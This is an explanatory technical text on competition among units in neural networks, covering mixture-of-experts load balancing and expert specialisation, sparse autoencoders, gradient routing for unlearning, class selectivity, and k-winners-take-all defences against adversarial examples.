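Many large language models use the same kind of competition on a much larger scale. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, each with its own hidden units. A router selects a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues popularised the sparse version in 2017.

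The router multiplies the token's representation u by a learned vector for each expert and turns the result into a score sᵢ, using softmax or a sigmoid function. The K experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer's output is

u + sum over the selected experts of sᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

This is k-winners-take-all between groups of units, and the backpropagated gradient trains the router.

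Without load balancing, a few experts in a mixture-of-experts network can end up with most of the tokens. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) describes a cycle in which the router sends more tokens to better-trained experts, which then receive more training. Idle experts waste expensive hardware, so engineers also have a financial reason to balance the load.

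The usual remedy adds a balancing loss,

α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_NP_N)

where fᵢ is the number of tokens expert i receives divided by its fair share, Pᵢ is its average score and α sets the strength. With four equally used experts whose scores average 0.25, the sum is 1. If every token goes to one expert with an average score of 0.7, the sum is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Token counts have no useful gradient, so training reduces this loss by lowering the scores of busy experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a weak balancing loss leaves the load uneven, while a strong one interferes with learning to predict text.

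Their alternative adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score when the router selects experts. The bias doesn't affect how much a selected expert contributes to the output. After each training batch, the bias decreases by a fixed amount, usually 0.001, for experts that received more tokens than average, and increases by the same amount for those that received fewer. This resembles DeSieno's conscience for competitive learning.

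Suppose a token scores 0.60 for expert A and 0.58 for expert B, and only one can win. If A is overloaded and B is underused, B wins this token after 11 batches, when the biased scores are 0.589 for A and 0.591 for B. A token that scores 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B still goes to A. The method therefore moves the tokens whose scores for the two experts are closest, and Han and Zhong prove a version of this for fixed scores.

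In Wang and colleagues' model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert received on average 72% more than its fair share of tokens with a balancing loss and 4% more with the adjusted bias. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, was 9.56 with the loss and 9.50 with the bias. A model with three billion parameters gave similar results. DeepSeek used the adjusted bias to train its V3 and V4 models.

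### How much text should the balance cover?

The amount of text over which an engineer balances the load may matter more than the balancing method. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) points out that training systems often compute the balancing loss separately for small groups of texts. If a group contains only code, the loss spreads that code over all the experts, so none can specialise in it. Balancing over a larger, mixed batch lets some experts take most of the code and others most of the prose.

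The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares balancing methods in one-billion-parameter models. The validation loss was 2.258 when a balancing loss applied to each text separately. It was 2.253 both when the balancing loss applied to a whole batch and with the adjusted bias, which also works on whole batches. The bias's advantage in this experiment therefore came from balancing over more text. In larger models, experts differed more between kinds of text with the bias than with a balancing loss. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), the Qwen3 models balance their load over a whole batch with a loss, while Kimi-VL uses biases.

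Using all experts equally often can still be the wrong goal. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that balancing can conflict with specialisation, although rarely used experts receive too little gradient without it. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026), where the true experts that generated the data are known, stronger balancing spread use more evenly across the trained experts, but they recovered the true ones less often. This happened even when the true experts were equally common, so uneven data can't be the only reason balancing does harm.

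### What do experts specialise in?

Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens and grammatical patterns. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts instead specialise in narrow tasks. In the OLMoE model, for example, one expert helps close brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and another completes the names of chemicals.

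One language model described each expert from the 20 passages where it contributed most, and another used the description to identify further passages. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. In a separate test on 30 experts, new sentences written to match an expert's description usually made that expert one of the top eight contributors to the predicted word. The router didn't select that expert in 80% of cases when the sentences were written for other experts.

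These descriptions fit an expert's strongest contributions, but probably not everything it does. In a model that selects 8 of 128 experts, balanced routing gives each expert an average of one token in 16. Closing LaTeX brackets can't account for that much ordinary text. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert handles many narrow, unrelated "micro-domains". This is compatible with the evidence from Herbst and colleagues, whose method would tend to find the micro-domain with the largest effect.

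In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each hidden unit inside the experts by its response, its output weights and the router's weight on its expert. They then selected the top 6.25% of units for each of several kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their top units, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

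The units that were important for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held units for other kinds. This could explain why some studies find experts that specialise in particular subjects and others don't. The important units also depended on the format, as multiple-choice questions and open-ended text about the same subject shared only 35% of their top units.

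Zhou and colleagues also followed models through training. The ranking of whole experts by importance stayed comparatively stable between checkpoints of the main training phase, while the ranking of individual units kept changing. An expert can therefore remain highly ranked while the relative importance of its hidden units changes.

Some specialisation is easy to measure. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers used each expert for Hebrew and English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts were used clearly more for one language than the other, versus about a quarter in a Nemotron model. But *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal representations, which needn't match human categories unless training explicitly encourages it.

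Herbst and colleagues tested whether dividing a layer into experts makes individual units more specialised by measuring how well a single hidden unit could identify each of 58 concepts. The best unit in a mixture-of-experts model usually did better than the best unit in an ordinary model, especially when the router selected a small share of the experts. This held even against an ordinary model that used seven times as many parameters per token.

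However, the comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models. They have more hidden units from which to pick the best one, and each expert was tested only on tokens the router had sent to it, so some of the sorting was already done. The results show that experts contain units that are easier to interpret on the tokens they receive, but not that competition alone made those units more specialised.

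### Sparse autoencoders and their dead units

Researchers also use k-winners-take-all to interpret models that have already been trained. A sparse autoencoder takes a model's internal activity, represents it with a few active units from a very large layer, and reconstructs the original activity from them. Ideally, each unit represents one concept.

In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed keeping only the k strongest units active. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to GPT-4 in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million units. In their experiments, up to 90% of the units stopped activating when the researchers took no precautions.

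They reduced the share of dead units to 7% in the largest autoencoder with two changes. First, they set each unit's initial incoming weights to match its output weights, so that a unit responds from the start to the pattern it would add to the reconstruction. Second, they trained the strongest of the dead units to reconstruct the residual error left by the winners. In Tian's theory of grokking, the residual directs units to missing features without this extra training target.

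A unit that wins often may still fail to respond to some examples of its concept. David Chanin and colleagues reported in 2024 that a unit for words beginning with a certain letter can stay inactive for some of those words, because a more specific unit already represents both the word and its first letter. Limiting the number of active units favours this arrangement, since one active unit can then represent what would otherwise take two. The general unit looks specialised, but it has exceptions that are easy to miss.

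### Does lateral inhibition speed up grokking?

If competition helps units specialise, it might also shorten the delay before a network generalises. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* tested this in networks with 1,000 hidden units, using many combinations of lateral inhibition and six other mechanisms. One task was to identify the three relevant numbers among 40, each 1 or −1, and multiply them.

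| Mechanisms in use | Average passes before perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| All seven | 18 |
| All except homeostasis | 35 |
| All except structural plasticity | 53 |
| Only homeostasis and structural plasticity | 22 |
| All except lateral inhibition and decorrelation | 17 |

Homeostasis raises the threshold of a unit that responds too often and lowers the threshold of one that responds too rarely. Structural plasticity keeps only the largest 35% of the incoming weights. These two mechanisms accounted for most of the improvement in the first task, where lateral inhibition added nothing. In a second task, where the network had to learn four clusters from partly mislabelled examples, removing lateral inhibition from the full set of mechanisms slowed generalisation slightly, but lateral inhibition alone didn't produce generalisation.

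This is weak evidence against competition, because the inhibition was weak. Each unit lost 0.18 times the average activity of the others. The homeostasis rule had a target of each unit being active on 12% of inputs. If 12% of the units respond with 1 and the rest with 0, the average is 0.12, so each unit loses only about 0.02, which is rarely enough to silence a strongly active unit. The homeostasis rule also pushes units to share the inputs, much as a conscience mechanism does in competitive learning, so it may have had some of the same effect as stronger competition.

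### Choosing in advance which units learn

Engineers can also decide which units learn from which examples. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, a plasticity gate that the designer sets by hand. The network processes every example normally, but a mask multiplies the backpropagated gradients. For one kind of data, the mask might be 1 for a chosen group of units and 0 for the others, so only the chosen group learns from it.

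In one experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and directed the gradients for 0 to 4 to one half of its compressed code and those for 5 to 9 to the other half. A new decoder that used only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. In small language models, they directed the gradients for one topic to extra units and later deleted those units to remove what the model had learned about the topic.

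The method can work even if some examples lack labels. Once the chosen units have learned a topic, they also respond to unlabelled examples of it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this reduces the error on those examples and so leaves the other units with less to learn, an effect they call absorption. If they are right, the mask only has to make the chosen units start learning the topic before the others, because all the units learn from the same remaining error.

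Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in December 2025. They tried to confine one language in a bilingual model, and biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, to units that they could then remove. When some labels were wrong, this method removed the unwanted knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering the training data did. Restoring the removed knowledge by further training took seven times as many steps as it did after a common unlearning method. The models were small, so the result may not carry over to large ones, where related subjects share many features.

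### Does forced specialisation help?

The most direct test changes how specialised the units are and leaves the rest of the network alone. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos did this in 2020 with a class selectivity index for each unit,

(response to its best class − response to the others) / (sum of the two)

using average responses. A unit that averages 3 for its best class and 1 for the others scores 0.5. They added the average index to the training loss, with a sign that either rewarded or penalised selectivity.

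Rewarding selectivity lowered test accuracy in every network tested, while penalising it often did little harm. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing selectivity nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty raised accuracy by more than two points. Individual units therefore don't have to prefer one class for a network to classify well.

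Selective units may matter more at the beginning of training. In 2023, Omkar Ranadive and colleagues followed a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet. Many class-selective units appeared in the first few passes through the data and then mostly faded. Suppressing selectivity during this period impaired the final network, while suppressing it later made little difference.

The modules that Rossigneux and Haroun trained became much more informative about the class with almost no loss of accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict Leavitt and Morcos, because a module contains over a hundred units and serves many related classes, so its units can still represent features that several classes share. Pushing each unit towards a single class prevents such sharing. Specialisation therefore probably reduces accuracy less in larger groups, although no experiment has compared the two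 methods in the same network.

Specialisation could also protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. In a second study, Leavitt and Morcos found that more selective networks made fewer mistakes on these inputs, but more on inputs with ordinary corruption such as blur and noise.

In 2020, Chang Xiao and colleagues made a stronger claim for k-winners-take-all units, which they used in place of ReLU. Standard attacks calculate how the loss changes with each pixel and follow that slope. With k-winners-take-all, a tiny change to the image can replace one winner with another, so the output jumps. Suppose two units respond with 1.00 and 0.99, their output weights are 1 and −1, and only the stronger one stays on. The output is 1. Raising the second response by 0.02 changes the output to −1.01. The gradient calculated before the change doesn't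 reflect this jump, because the losing unit's gradient is zero.

The network was therefore harder to attack by following gradients, but changes to the image could still fool it. Later in 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient from many small random changes to the image, which smooths out the jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy almost to zero in a network with no other protection. A version also trained on attacked images had a reported accuracy of about 52% under attack, but a standard set of stronger attacks reduced that to below 20%.

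*Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a different defence, in which the winner in each small block is picked at random and units with stronger responses are more likely to win. The randomness also makes gradients unreliable, so a convincing test of the defence has to average over many draws before calculating each step of an attack.
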